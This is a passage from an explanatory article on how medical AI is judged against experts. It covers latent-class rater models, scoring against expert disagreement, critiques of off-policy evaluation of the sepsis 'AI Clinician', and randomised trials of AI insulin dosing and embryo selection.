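and the probability of thickening is 0.0037 / 0.0136, or 27%. If radiologist 2 is the only one to report it, the same calculation gives 6%, because radiologist 2 raises more false alarms. A majority vote would treat the two X-rays alike.

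The method also corrects the bias in scoring panel members against their own majority label. Radiologist 1 missed only 14.5% of cases when scored that way, but 23.5% after correction. The corrected rates are imprecise because only about 90 of the men had thickening, and the standard error on radiologist 1's rate is 11 percentage points. The data show fairly clearly that radiologist 2 raised more false alarms than the other two, but not that radiologist 2 missed more cases.

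Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023) report in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* that, with small samples, the original procedure often estimates that a rater has a probability of exactly 0 or 1 of giving a particular answer, which is rarely plausible. Their software avoids this by adding prior information, roughly equivalent to eight imaginary earlier ratings of which 60% were correct. The resulting estimates are more plausible, but they partly reflect the built-in assumption that raters are usually right.

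### Counting unknowns against data

Error rates can sometimes be calculated without knowing the truth, depending partly on how many unknowns there are. With *R* raters giving yes-or-no answers, the unknowns are each rater's false alarm rate and miss rate, plus the prevalence, for a total of 2*R* + 1. The raters can produce 2ᴿ patterns of answers. The shares of these patterns must add up to 100%, so the data supply 2ᴿ − 1 independent numbers.

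| Raters | Unknowns | Independent numbers in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |
| 4 | 9 | 15 |
| 5 | 11 | 31 |

One doctor and one machine are therefore not enough. Three raters are the minimum, but they leave no spare data for checking the assumptions. Four raters leave six degrees of freedom, so researchers can test whether the model fits, although Walter and Irwig warn that the test may miss real problems.

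More answer options require far more data. In Dawid and Skene's example, five anaesthetists graded patients' fitness for surgery on a four-point scale, and one of them graded every patient three times. That gives 63 unknowns and 5,120 possible patterns of grades, most of which will never occur in a study of ordinary size. Walter and Irwig expect the estimates in such cases to be very unstable unless the sample is very large.

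### The Hui–Walter result

Two raters can be enough if they assess two groups of patients and the disease is more common in one group than in the other. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) assumes that each test, here a rater, has the same error rates in both groups. That leaves six unknowns, four error rates and two prevalences, and the data supply six independent numbers to estimate them, three from each group.

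Each number gives an equation. For the share of a group that tests positive on both tests, it is

share = prevalence × (1 − *β*₁)(1 − *β*₂) + (1 − prevalence) × *α*₁*α*₂

where *α* is a test's false alarm rate and *β* is its miss rate. If both groups had the same prevalence, the second group would only repeat the first group's equations.

Hui and Walter applied this method to two skin tests for tuberculosis, the standard Mantoux test and the newer Tine test. One group came from a school district in the southern United States and the other from a sanatorium in Missouri.

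| | Both positive | Only Mantoux positive | Only Tine positive | Both negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School district (555 people) | 14 | 4 | 9 | 528 |
| Sanatorium (1,322 people) | 887 | 31 | 37 | 367 |

From these eight counts they estimated that 2.7% of the first group and 71.7% of the second were infected, and that the Mantoux test missed 3.4% of infections and the Tine test 3.1%. Laboratory cultures offered a partial check. Among 362 patients whose cultures had confirmed tuberculosis, the Mantoux test missed 3.0% and the Tine test 3.3%.

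The method came impressively close to the right miss rates without using any cultures, but it ranked the two tests in the opposite order. The difference is well within the margin of error in both cases, so neither result shows which test is better. Showing that AI outperforms doctors requires ranking them, and estimating a small difference between two raters takes much more data than estimating roughly how good each one is.

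The equations also have a second solution that fits equally well, in which 97% of the people in the school district are infected and the Mantoux test misses 99% of them. Hui and Walter rule this out by assuming that the standard test is better than chance. That assumption is safe for a skin test and for most diagnoses, but less safe for a disputed treatment that the profession may have been getting wrong for years.

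Their assumption that the tests' errors are independent is more doubtful. Hui and Walter say it should be reasonable for tests that work in unrelated ways, such as an X-ray and a blood test. But both of their tests measure the skin's reaction to tuberculosis proteins, so a patient whose immune system barely reacts could test negative on both. There is no sign in the culture results that this distorted the miss rates much, but those results can't be used to check the false alarm rates.

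The assumption of equal error rates can also fail. Walter and Irwig describe work on schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, which assumed that infections are heavier, and so harder to miss, where the disease is common. Using the Hui–Walter method to compare an AI system with doctors at a screening clinic and a specialist hospital would raise the same problem, because the hospital's patients are likely to have more obvious disease.

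### When raters share errors

Hui and Walter cite a 1971 study of computer diagnosis of asthma and other lung diseases, and point out that treating the physician's diagnosis as correct makes the computer's error rate look too high. Modelling the true diagnosis as unknown would solve this if the physicians' errors were independent, but if several physicians make the same mistakes, the model can overstate the computer's error rate as much as the old method did.

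An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Two experts and a machine answer yes-or-no questions, half of which have the answer "yes". On 10% of the questions, both experts make the same mistake. On the rest, each expert is right 80% of the time, with independent errors. Each expert is therefore right on 72% of all questions, and the two agree on 71.2%.

Compare two machines. One is flawless. The other shares the experts' common mistakes but makes no others, so it is right 90% of the time. Fitting the Dawid–Skene model to an unlimited number of such questions, separately for each machine, gives these results:

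| | True accuracy | Williams index | Accuracy estimated by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawless machine | 100% | 1.01 | 84% |
| Machine that shares the common mistakes | 90% | 1.15 | 99% |
| Each expert | 72% | not applicable | 83% |

The model's estimates put the flawless machine barely above the experts and the machine that shares their mistakes close to perfect. This happens because the model cannot represent a shared mistake. When both experts give the same wrong answer, their agreement counts as evidence that they are right and the flawless machine is wrong. With three raters, the model also fits the data perfectly, so the researcher cannot detect the problem by checking the fit. A third expert of the same kind would add enough data to test the fit, and a large sample would then show that the model fits badly, but it would not show the cause.

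The same ambiguity affects the asbestos study. Walter and Irwig note that radiologist 2's higher error rates could mean that radiologist 2 was less accurate or used different criteria. They could also arise if radiologists 1 and 3 tended to make the same mistakes. If an AI system read images differently from every doctor, any higher error rates it showed would have the same possible explanations.

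Shared errors are common because doctors learn from the same textbooks and some patients are hard for anyone to diagnose. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* examined images of skin lesions that both neural networks and dermatologists tended to misclassify. The dermatologists' kappa with the recorded labels was 0.08 on these images and 0.61 on a control set. Their kappa with one another on the difficult images was 0.275, using a version of kappa for several raters. They seem to have agreed with one another more than with the labels, as they would if they shared errors. Poor image quality only partly explained why these images were difficult.

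Researchers can add terms for shared errors to the model, but each term adds an unknown. They can also vary the assumed overlap in errors and report how the answer changes, as Olayinka did for the breast cancer slides. Those slides came from a collection with labels inferred by a version of the Dawid–Skene procedure, but Olayinka declined to treat the labels as the truth and instead estimated agreement with a future reader.

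Olayinka also tested the approach on 800 simulated datasets with deliberately difficult features. The estimated difference in readers' agreement with the AI between reading with and without suggestions met a preset standard of stability in 14 of 16 combinations of model and scenario. The common problem was a link between the AI's answers and the readers' answers that differed between the two conditions. So a comparison can be trustworthy even when the absolute figures are not, if both sides are distorted equally. Equal distortion is hard to assume when comparing an AI system with an outside doctor, because a system trained on specialists' labels may share far more of the panel's errors than the doctor does.

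### Keeping the disagreement in the score

Newer methods score the AI against the full distribution of expert answers rather than trying to recover a single true label. Cases where experts disagree therefore count differently from cases where they all agree.

*Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023; journal version 2025) developed such a method for photographs of 419 skin conditions. Several dermatologists ranked possible diagnoses for each case by likelihood, sometimes with ties. In one difficult case, six dermatologists mostly named haemangioma, a harmless growth of blood vessels, and melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

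One version of the method works like this:

1. Give each dermatologist's first choice a weight of 1, the second 1/2 and the third 1/3. Add up the weights for each diagnosis and divide by the total. If tied diagnoses each get the full weight for their rank, haemangioma receives 30% and melanoma 29%.
2. Treat these shares as uncertain. Draw 1,000 alternative sets of shares from a Dirichlet distribution, which scatters them around the originals. A reliability setting controls the scatter, and the more one trusts the dermatologists, the smaller it is.
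3. In each draw, take the diagnosis with the largest share as the correct answer and check whether it is on the AI's list.
4. Average the results over all draws and all cases.

As a formula:

uncertainty-adjusted accuracy = average over cases and draws of [1 if the draw's top diagnosis is on the AI's list, otherwise 0]

The usual evaluation stops after the first step and takes haemangioma as the answer. Two AI models each listed three diagnoses for this case. Both lists included haemangioma, so this evaluation would mark both models right, but only model B's list included melanoma. Under the new method, model B was right in 99% of draws and model A in 52%. A second version, which uses Plackett–Luce, a standard statistical model of rankings, gave 100% for model B and 70% for model A. The new scores reflect the difference between the lists, which is useful because missing a possible melanoma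 could delay treatment.

In at least a quarter of the cases, the draws often disagreed about which diagnosis came first. The single-label method typically overstated the models' performance, and accuracy varied by up to 4% between the most and least favourable draws. Scores fell much further when the AI's top two or three diagnoses had to match the dermatologists' top two or three. The ranking of the four models also changed, so a developer might have chosen a different model on this measure than on single labels.

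The uncertainty also extended to decisions about care. Previous work had grouped the 419 conditions into low, medium and high risk, because advice such as whether to see a specialist depends more on the risk than on the exact diagnosis. The dermatologists' answers left less doubt about the risk group than about the condition, but the risk group was still unclear in many cases.

Single labels can also make a system's statements about its own certainty misleading. A companion paper, *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023), studied a method that gives a list of diagnoses long enough to include the right one in a chosen share of cases. The researchers tuned the method to reach 72% on labels decided by vote, but the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average when checked against the dermatologists' own answers.

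All these results depend on the reliability setting, which has no correct value, so Stutz and colleagues report results for a range of settings. With unlimited trust in the dermatologists, the scatter disappears and the method reduces to ordinary accuracy. Stutz and colleagues also warn that adding more dermatologists may not necessarily bring the estimated shares closer to the truth, because the statistical model of how dermatologists answer may be wrong.

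### Scoring against vote shares

Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, recommend a simpler approach that needs no random draws. Each image gets a number *p* between 0 and 1, such as the share of experts who called it positive, and the AI ranks the images from most to least suspicious. The ordinary AUC counts how often a positive image ranks above a negative one. The "soft" version considers every pair of images and weights it by how far the experts regarded the higher one as positive and the lower one as negative:

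soft AUC = Σ *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ᵢ) / (*n*₊*n*₋), summed over all pairs in which image *j* ranks above image *i*

Here *n*₊ is the sum of all the *p* values and *n*₋ is the sum of all the (1 − *p*) values.

The table uses four images with vote shares of 1, 0.6, 0.4 and 0. It shows what happens when an AI ranks them perfectly or swaps two of them.

| AI's ranking, by vote share | AUC with majority labels | Soft AUC |
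|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.6, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| 1, 0.4, 0.6, 0 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0.6, 1, 0.4, 0 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

With majority labels, swapping the two disputed images lowers the score by 25 points, although the experts hardly distinguished them. Ranking a disputed image above a unanimous one does not lower the score. The soft measure penalises the second mistake more than the first. Even a perfect ranking scores below 1 on the soft measure, so soft and ordinary scores are not directly comparable.

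Lionetti and colleagues compared four image-recognition networks on nine tasks involving skin lesions and chest X-rays. The soft measures often changed which network came first, and several times favoured VGG-16, a 2014 network that many researchers now regard as outdated. In a wider set of 13 tasks, the soft measures also gave more stable rankings when the researchers resampled the annotations. But with only four networks per task, small differences can change the order. The skin lesion labels also came from students, so they are weak evidence of how much clinicians disagree. Nobody has yet tested whether choosing a network this way leads to better care. *How to Evaluate Medical AI* (2025) also compares AI with the spread of several experts' opinions instead of a single reference answer.

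All these scores are limited because a vote share is not the probability of disease. If only one of three retina specialists spots a tiny bulge in a blood vessel, the vote share is 33%, even though the bulge is certainly there. An AI that detects the bulge gets a third of the credit, or none if all three specialists overlook it.

### From diagnosis to treatment

The Dawid–Skene and Hui–Walter methods suit diagnosis because a patient either has tuberculosis or does not. Pullin and colleagues note that such models make sense only where there is a meaningful true answer to estimate. Many questions about treatment do not have one, although some do, such as whether a prescription conflicts with a recorded allergy.

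In the blood thinner example, doctors agree on every risk but differ on how bad a bleed is compared with a stroke. If six of ten doctors prescribe the drug to borderline patients and four do not, a model that assumes one hidden truth would tend to treat the majority's choice as correct and count the other four doctors as missing patients who needed the drug. An AI system that asked each patient which outcome they feared more, and prescribed accordingly, would appear to make random mistakes.

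One could instead ask experts whether each treatment is acceptable, and model their yes-or-no answers. With MYCIN's eight evaluators, the model would have 17 unknowns and 255 independent numbers to estimate them from, so it could in principle be solved. But it would estimate whatever the evaluators had in common when they called a prescription acceptable, which could be sound judgement about what helps patients or shared habit.

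Agreement ratios are easier to apply to treatment advice, because they don't assume a hidden correct answer. They also compare a program's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another, which the studies of Watson for Oncology did not do. The Dutch lung cancer boards agreed with one another 57% of the time, so a program that agreed with them 57% of the time would have a Williams index of 1. A hospital without such a board could reasonably take this as a sign that the program's advice resembles a specialist board's. But an index of 1.2 would not show that the program's advice was better than the boards'.

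Medical schools already use the Script Concordance Test for questions without a settled answer. Students judge how much a new piece of information strengthens or weakens an assumption about a patient, in situations that are unclear even to experts. Vanbelle and Albert analysed the answers of 39 trainee general practitioners in Liège to 34 such questions, which a panel of 11 experts had also answered. On 12 of the questions, no answer had the support of half the panel.

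The results depended heavily on the scoring method. Average weighted kappa was 0.49 when the standard was the panel's most popular answer, and 0.66 when the researchers kept only questions on which at least half the experts agreed. It was 0.61 with Vanbelle and Albert's coefficient, which uses every expert's answer. One trainee ranked from 9th to 20th depending on the method. An AI system could likewise score below the average doctor under one method and above it under another with the same answers.

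Scoring against the spread of expert answers also works for treatment, if the spread is taken to describe current practice. This method avoids calling a treatment wrong just because it narrowly lost a vote. But when opinion is widely scattered, the method barely distinguishes good choices from bad ones. For the man with a tumour behind the knee, the best plan could match at most two of the 21 boards, or about 10%, while a poor plan proposed by one board would match 5%. Telling the two apart would require evidence about how such patients fare after each treatment.

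## Judging treatment policies from hospital records

Hospital records show which treatments thousands of similar patients received and who survived, so researchers can try to score a treatment rule by deaths instead of by expert opinion. With this standard, they could find that every doctor in the hospital was wrong. The main difficulty is that a record shows only the outcome of the treatment the doctor gave.

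Researchers call a treatment rule a policy. Off-policy evaluation uses past records to estimate how patients would have fared under a different rule. The best-known example concerns sepsis, in which the body's reaction to an infection damages its own organs and can make blood pressure fall dangerously low. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids through a drip and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. *Artificial intelligence in health care* notes that how to balance the two is still debated.

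### How the AI Clinician learned its rule

Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, used intensive care records to learn a rule for dosing both treatments. They coded the records and learned the rule as follows:

1. **States.** They divided up to 72 hours of each patient's stay into four-hour steps, each described by 48 variables such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results. A clustering program sorted the steps into 750 groups of similar ones, called states.
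2. **Treatments.** Each drug had five dose levels, from none to high, which gives 25 combinations.
3. **Rewards.** A patient who was alive after 90 days scored +100 and one who died scored −100. Each further step before the end of the record shrank the score by 1%.
4. **Transitions.** They counted how often patients in each state moved to each other state after each treatment, and ignored transitions that occurred fewer than five times.
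5. **Learning.** An algorithm started with a random rule, calculated the expected score of each treatment in each state, switched to the best one, and repeated this until nothing changed.

The researchers built 500 rules from 17,083 admissions to a Boston hospital, using different random groupings of the data. They kept the rule with the highest lower confidence limit on its estimated value, then tested it on 79,073 admissions to 128 other American intensive care units. Its median estimated value there was 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors' own treatment. The rule recommended less fluid than the doctors gave, and it recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while the doctors used them 17% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses happened to match the rule's recommendations.

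Komorowski and colleagues concluded that the value of the AI's treatment was "on average reliably higher than human clinicians". A later paper on the Boston data made a stronger claim in its title, *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning*.

### Importance sampling

To estimate the value of a rule that nobody followed, researchers look for patients whose doctors happened to do what the rule recommends, and give those patients extra weight. This is importance sampling. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, give the basic formula:

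estimated value = (1/*N*) Σ *w*ₙ*R*ₙ

Here *N* is the number of patients, *R*ₙ is patient *n*'s score, and the weight *w*ₙ is a product over all the decisions in that patient's record:

*w*ₙ = ∏ₜ [ *e*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) / *b*(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ) ]

For each decision, *e* is the probability that the new rule would choose the recorded treatment *a*ₜ in state *s*ₜ, and *b* is the probability that doctors would. Suppose doctors give a drug to 20% of patients in some state and the rule would give it to all of them. Each patient who received the drug then has a weight of 1 / 0.2 = 5 and counts as five patients, while the others have a weight of 0. The AI Clinician study used a more stable version, which divides by the sum of the weights instead of by *N*.

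The trouble comes with repeated decisions. Suppose that doctors match the rule in 30% of decisions, independently, and that each patient has five decisions. The share of records that follow the rule throughout is

0.3⁵ = 0.00243

or about 24 records out of 10,000. Each has a weight of about 412, and the other 9,976 count for nothing. If four of the 24 patients died, the estimated mortality would be 17%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 5% to 37%. If mortality under the doctors' own treatment was 20%, the rule would look better than the doctors, but one more death would make it look worse.

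A match rate of 30% is not unusually low. In the AI Clinician's test data, doctors gave close to the recommended vasopressor dose 58% of the time and close to the recommended fluid dose 36% of the time. The Boston patients also averaged about 14 steps, not five. Decisions about one patient aren't independent, so more records match than this arithmetic gives, but many of the matching records belong to stable patients who needed little treatment.

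### How few patients the estimates rest on

Gottesman and colleagues measured the problem on the same Boston database, using a rule they had learned in a similar way. Of 3,855 test patients, only 25 on average had a weight above zero. These patients were also unrepresentative, staying about 15 hours on average, compared with 52 hours for all patients. Even a rule that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the full course of treatment for only 167 patients.

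To avoid discarding so many records, Komorowski and colleagues evaluated the AI as if it chose its preferred treatment 99% of the time and some other treatment 1% of the time, so that no record had a weight of exactly zero. The extra records add limited information, because their weights are so small. If the 24 other treatments share the 1% equally, a single mismatch between the clinician's treatment and the AI's preferred one makes a record's weight about 2,400 times smaller, other things being equal.

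The AI Clinician's score of 84.5 seems too high. With the 1% discount, a survivor followed for 14 steps scores about 88. If stays in the test data were about as long as those in Boston, a score of 84.5 would mean that only about 2% of patients died under the AI's rule. The actual hospital death rate was 16.4%, and it is hard to believe that adjusting two treatments would have saved nearly all of those patients. The lower quartile of the estimates, 84.3, equals the score of one survivor followed for the full 72 hours. One explanation is that a few surviving patients received almost all the weight in the estimates.

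### Sicker patients get more treatment

Doctors treat the sickest patients most aggressively, and those patients die most often anyway. An analysis that does not fully account for severity will therefore make treatment look harmful. In this invented example, a drug cuts deaths by a fifth among both severely and mildly ill patients:

| | Given the drug | Deaths | Not given the drug | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
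| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 8 (8%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| All patients | 500 | 168 (34%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

A program trained with data on how ill each patient is will learn to give the drug, but one trained only on the bottom row will learn to withhold it, because mortality looks almost twice as high with the drug as without. The AI Clinician used 48 variables, which must have removed much of this confounding by severity, but no statistical test can show that the records include everything that influenced the doctors. For example, a doctor may notice that a patient looks grey and confused before any recorded number changes.

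Gottesman and colleagues found signs of this problem in their own learned rules, which tended to recommend minimal treatment for the most severely ill patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the algorithm favoured an option they had rarely tried. One of the team's estimators ranked a policy of never giving anyone fluids or vasopressors above all the others.

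Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, pointed out a similar result in the AI Clinician study, where a "zero drug" policy scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models. They argued that the scoring method ignores hard cases. When a very sick patient dies despite good care, the death counts against the doctors but hardly counts against an AI that would have done something else.

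The AI Clinician's developers replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) that the zero-drug estimate is misleading because it uses only patients who received neither drug, who were the healthiest. They argued that the AI's estimate did not have this bias because the AI recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. They are right about the zero-drug policy, but their explanation means that the method can rank a bad policy above the doctors. Although the AI recommended more vasopressor overall, it still recommended none about 70% of the time, so the records that matched its advice could also have come mostly from healthier patients.

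The lower mortality among patients whose doses matched the AI's advice is weak evidence too. Gottesman and colleagues plotted mortality against the gap between the dose patients received and the dose recommended by each of three rules: their learned rule, random treatment and no treatment. Mortality was lowest near a gap of zero for all three, and for vasopressors the curves were indistinguishable. Most recommended doses were close to zero on the scale of the graph, so the patients with large gaps were mainly those whose doctors had given them a lot of the drug because they were very ill. Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, who helped develop the AI Clinician, also co-wrote this critique.

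### Choices about coding

Researchers must decide how to summarise a patient's condition, and seemingly minor choices can change which treatments the AI recommends. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 states and learned a treatment rule, then repeated both steps four times, starting the sorting from a different random point each time. The new rules agreed with the first on only 26% of treatment choices. With 200 states, agreement fell to 14%. The AI Clinician study kept the AI's rule fixed and modelled the doctors' behaviour with 500 different groupings of patients. The AI's lower confidence limit exceeded the doctors' upper limit in 66.4% of those groupings.

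Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour steps. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single step. The record might then show a patient with normal average pressure who received a vasopressor, and an algorithm could learn to give the drug to patients who don't need it. Komorowski and colleagues accepted that four hours was coarse and called it a compromise with the available data. *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Sun and Tang, 2026) found that steps of one or two hours gave the best and most stable results overall.

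Off-policy evaluation may miss such errors because it uses the same simplified data. *The hidden risks of temporal resampling in clinical reinforcement learning* (2026) describes a way to check this by running learned rules in simulators, including one for insulin treatment in type 1 diabetes. A fuller account published in November, *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, reports that rules learned from evenly spaced steps could adapt poorly to irregular timing, and that standard evaluation on similarly processed data did not reveal this problem.

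The two sides also disagreed about what to reward the AI for. Jeter and colleagues wanted to reward it for keeping blood pressure up, because that is what these treatments do directly. Komorowski and colleagues answered that trials had found no difference in mortality between blood pressure targets, and that improving such numbers can worsen long-term survival. Rewarding survival is safer if the aim is to keep patients alive. But every survivor then earns the same reward, including one left with severe disability, and the algorithm receives it only once, after many decisions.

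### When the advice looks wrong to doctors

Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the system from 5,366 patients who had all received both treatments. Its estimated value was well above the doctors', yet for one patient it recommended no treatment during much of a 15-hour stretch in which blood pressure was below the usual target. Komorowski and colleagues fairly objected that this was a different model trained on a small part of the data, and that one unusual patient is weak evidence. Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, the AI Clinician recommended a treatment that more than 5% of patients had received. That makes its individual recommendations less unusual, although in the other 237 states, 5% of patients or fewer had received the recommended treatment.

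Asking doctors whether a rule looks sensible is a good way to catch artefacts such as withholding treatment from the sickest patients, but it makes expert opinion the standard again. A rule that was better than current practice would also surprise doctors in some cases, and the records may contain too few matching patients to show whether a surprising recommendation is an error or an improvement.

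### Learned rules since 2025

Researchers continue to report rules that score higher than doctors. Purwanti, Hasya Puspa Kasih and Chandra Satria Arisgraha (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Management*, compared theirs with doctors' past treatment using three estimators:

| Estimator | Learned rule | Doctors |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted importance sampling | 9.18 | 8.60 |
| Fitted Q evaluation | 18.42 | 17.76 |
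| Weighted doubly robust | 17.80 | 17.50 |

The rule scores higher than the doctors under each estimator, but by less than 0.7 points, while the doctors' estimated score varies by about nine points between estimators. The estimators may not measure quite the same thing, but that spread makes it hard to put much trust in such a small lead.

The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025), addresses the narrower question of when to add the drug vasopressin for patients already receiving norepinephrine, the standard first vasopressor. According to *Severity-stratified vasopressor-escalation strategies in septic shock*, the guideline's suggested threshold comes from expert practice, not randomised evidence, so a guideline-based score would not settle when to add vasopressin.

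The researchers learned a rule from 3,608 patients in California and tested it on 10,217 patients at 227 other hospitals. Under the rule, 87% of those patients would have been started on vasopressin, while doctors started it in 31%. After adjustment for recorded differences, patients had lower odds of dying in hospital when their treatment matched the rule (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

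This is better evidence than the AI Clinician's because each step involves one yes-or-no decision instead of 25 options, the steps last an hour, and the result was similar across three outside datasets. But the result was no longer statistically significant when the researchers used two-hour steps or gave every part of the reward equal weight. They also calculated that an unrecorded factor could explain the whole result if it was linked to both following the rule and dying by a ratio of about 1.46. The data did not include the source of the infection or how quickly doctors controlled it, and either could plausibly be such a factor.

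Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026), in *ABC'S of AI*, add that the benefit is larger than earlier trials suggest. Those trials put the relative risk of death with vasopressin-type drugs at 0.95 (interval 0.87 to 1.04). Better timing could explain part of the gap. Murray and colleagues also criticise the reward, which subtracted 20 points for a death and added one each time the norepinephrine dose fell. Before discounting, 21 reductions would outweigh a death. Because vasopressin lets doctors use less norepinephrine, this reward favours starting it even if it saves nobody. The flaw affects the rule the algorithm learned, but not the later comparison of deaths.

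### Prospective tests

Komorowski and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the AI Clinician was "nowhere near ready" to be a medical device, and it has since reached only feasibility studies. MedPath's *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System* describes a plan to run it in two British hospital trusts, at first without showing its advice to the doctors on duty. A second study, XP2, runs the system in real time with 64 participants, doctors and patients combined. The outcomes that MedPath lists include whether doctors agree with the suggested dose and whether they would stop a machine from giving it. These are useful for judging safety and acceptance, but they cannot show that patients do better. Neither study appears to have any published results.

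Trials have tested the general direction of the AI Clinician's advice, though not the system itself. *Early Vasopressor Initiation Before Complete Fluid Resuscitation in Adults With Septic Shock*, a 2026 review, reports that two large randomised trials of starting vasopressors early found no improvement in survival. It attributes the conflicting results of records-based studies mainly to confounding by severity and varying definitions. The trials applied one strategy to everybody, so the AI Clinician could still be right about which patients need less fluid.

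A closer test is under way for vasopressin. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial in which 13 hospitals in Utah and Idaho alternate between starting the drug when the dose of other vasopressors is low and starting it when that dose is high. BiotechHunter's *Vasopressin for Septic Shock Pragmatic Trial* lists 2,050 participants and a primary completion date of July 2026, but no results seem to be out yet. The trial will test whether starting vasopressin earlier, the learned rule's main recommendation, saves lives, but it will not test the rule itself.

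### What records can establish

Records can show how much doctors' treatment varies and how patients fare under usual care. They can also show that a claim about a treatment lacks support, for instance because only 25 patients received that treatment throughout. If doctors often use each of two treatments in similar patients, and the records include the main reasons for choosing between them, a careful comparison can be good evidence about which works better.

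A claim to outperform doctors is harder to support. A rule that nearly always agrees with doctors matches many records, so the estimate of its performance is fairly precise, but as with concordance, it can't be much better than they are. If the rule often disagrees with doctors, few patients have received what it recommends, and the estimate is less precise. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues therefore expect records to be most reliable for "refining existing practices rather than discovering new treatment approaches".

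Some developers now design their systems around this limit. *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (2026) presents a language-model system that chooses treatments by weighing their estimated outcomes against how closely they match what doctors did. Staying close to recorded practice should make the system's estimated value more trustworthy, but it leaves less room to improve on the doctors. The system assigns a probability to each treatment on a fixed list, which importance sampling requires and free-text advice does not provide. It writes its explanation only after choosing the treatment, so the explanation cannot influence the choice.

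## Randomised trials with patient outcomes

A randomised trial avoids the confounding that distorts comparisons based on hospital records, because chance decides whether an AI system or a clinician guides a patient's treatment. The two groups should then start out about equally ill, even in ways nobody recorded. If one group fares better by more than chance can explain, the treatment decisions are the likely cause.

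Nobody has to label any single decision correct. Researchers still can't see how a patient would have fared under the other choice, but random assignment lets them estimate the average gap:

average outcome in the AI group − average outcome in the clinician group ≈ average of (outcome if the AI chooses − outcome if a clinician chooses)

This result would stand even if experts disagreed about half the cases, and a trial can show that all the experts were wrong. People do have to agree on which outcome to count before the trial starts.

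### Insulin dosing

Insulin dosing is the clearest test so far, because a sensor can record glucose day and night and specialists broadly agree on a target range of 70 to 180 mg/dL. *Real-Time AI-Assisted Insulin Titration System for Glucose Control* (Ying, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested a dosing system on 149 adults with type 2 diabetes in three Shanghai hospitals. For five days, the system recommended doses for half the patients, and endocrinologists with more than ten years' experience set the doses for the rest. Glucose stayed in range 76.4% of the time in the AI group and 73.6% in the doctors' group.

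The researchers set out to show that the AI was noninferior, which they defined beforehand as no more than 6 percentage points worse than the doctors, or about 86 more minutes a day outside the target range. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 2.7 points worse than the doctors to 8.0 points better. The whole interval lies above −6, so the AI met the noninferiority criterion. The interval also includes zero, so the trial did not show that the AI was better. If the true advantage were 2.7 points, a trial would need about 1,200 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

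Physicians reviewed every recommendation in the AI group and adopted 752 of 760, so the glucose results are almost entirely due to the AI. The safety results are harder to attribute, because physicians may have prevented harm by rejecting the other eight doses.

Nimri and colleagues had reported a similar result in *Nature Medicine* in 2020. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* describes their six-month trial of automated dose advice for 108 people aged 10 to 21 with type 1 diabetes who used insulin pumps. Time in range was 50.2% with the AI and 51.6% with physicians, which met the trial's test for noninferiority. The comparison was demanding because the physicians' dosing was intensive, according to *Utility and precision evidence of technology*.

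Other insulin trials report clear improvements over weaker alternatives. In *A Bayesian decision support system for automated insulin doses*, 84 adults used either an adaptive system or a calculator with fixed settings. After 12 weeks, HbA1c, a measure of average glucose over recent months, had fallen by 0.4 percentage points more with the adaptive system. The University of Virginia (2026) reported a 30-patient trial that compared an algorithm with patients' own adjustments. Neither trial shows how the algorithm would perform against a specialist.

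Some studies have no comparison group. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, average glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L in 16 patients, but patients under close medical attention often improve whether a doctor or an AI sets the dose. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* (Rodrigues, Catharin and colleagues, 2026) found only seven randomised trials, one with six participants, and concluded that the systems achieve results comparable to conventional care.

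### Choosing embryos and reading mammograms

Fertility clinics often have several usable embryos and must decide which to transfer first. In *Deep learning versus manual morphology-based embryo selection in IVF* (2024), Illingworth, Venetis and colleagues randomly assigned 1,066 women at 14 clinics to have either an algorithm or embryologists choose. Slightly fewer women became pregnant in the algorithm's group. To conclude that the algorithm was about as good as the embryologists, the trial had to rule out a shortfall of more than 5 percentage points, and the confidence interval included larger shortfalls. The trial did not establish that the algorithm was worse, either.

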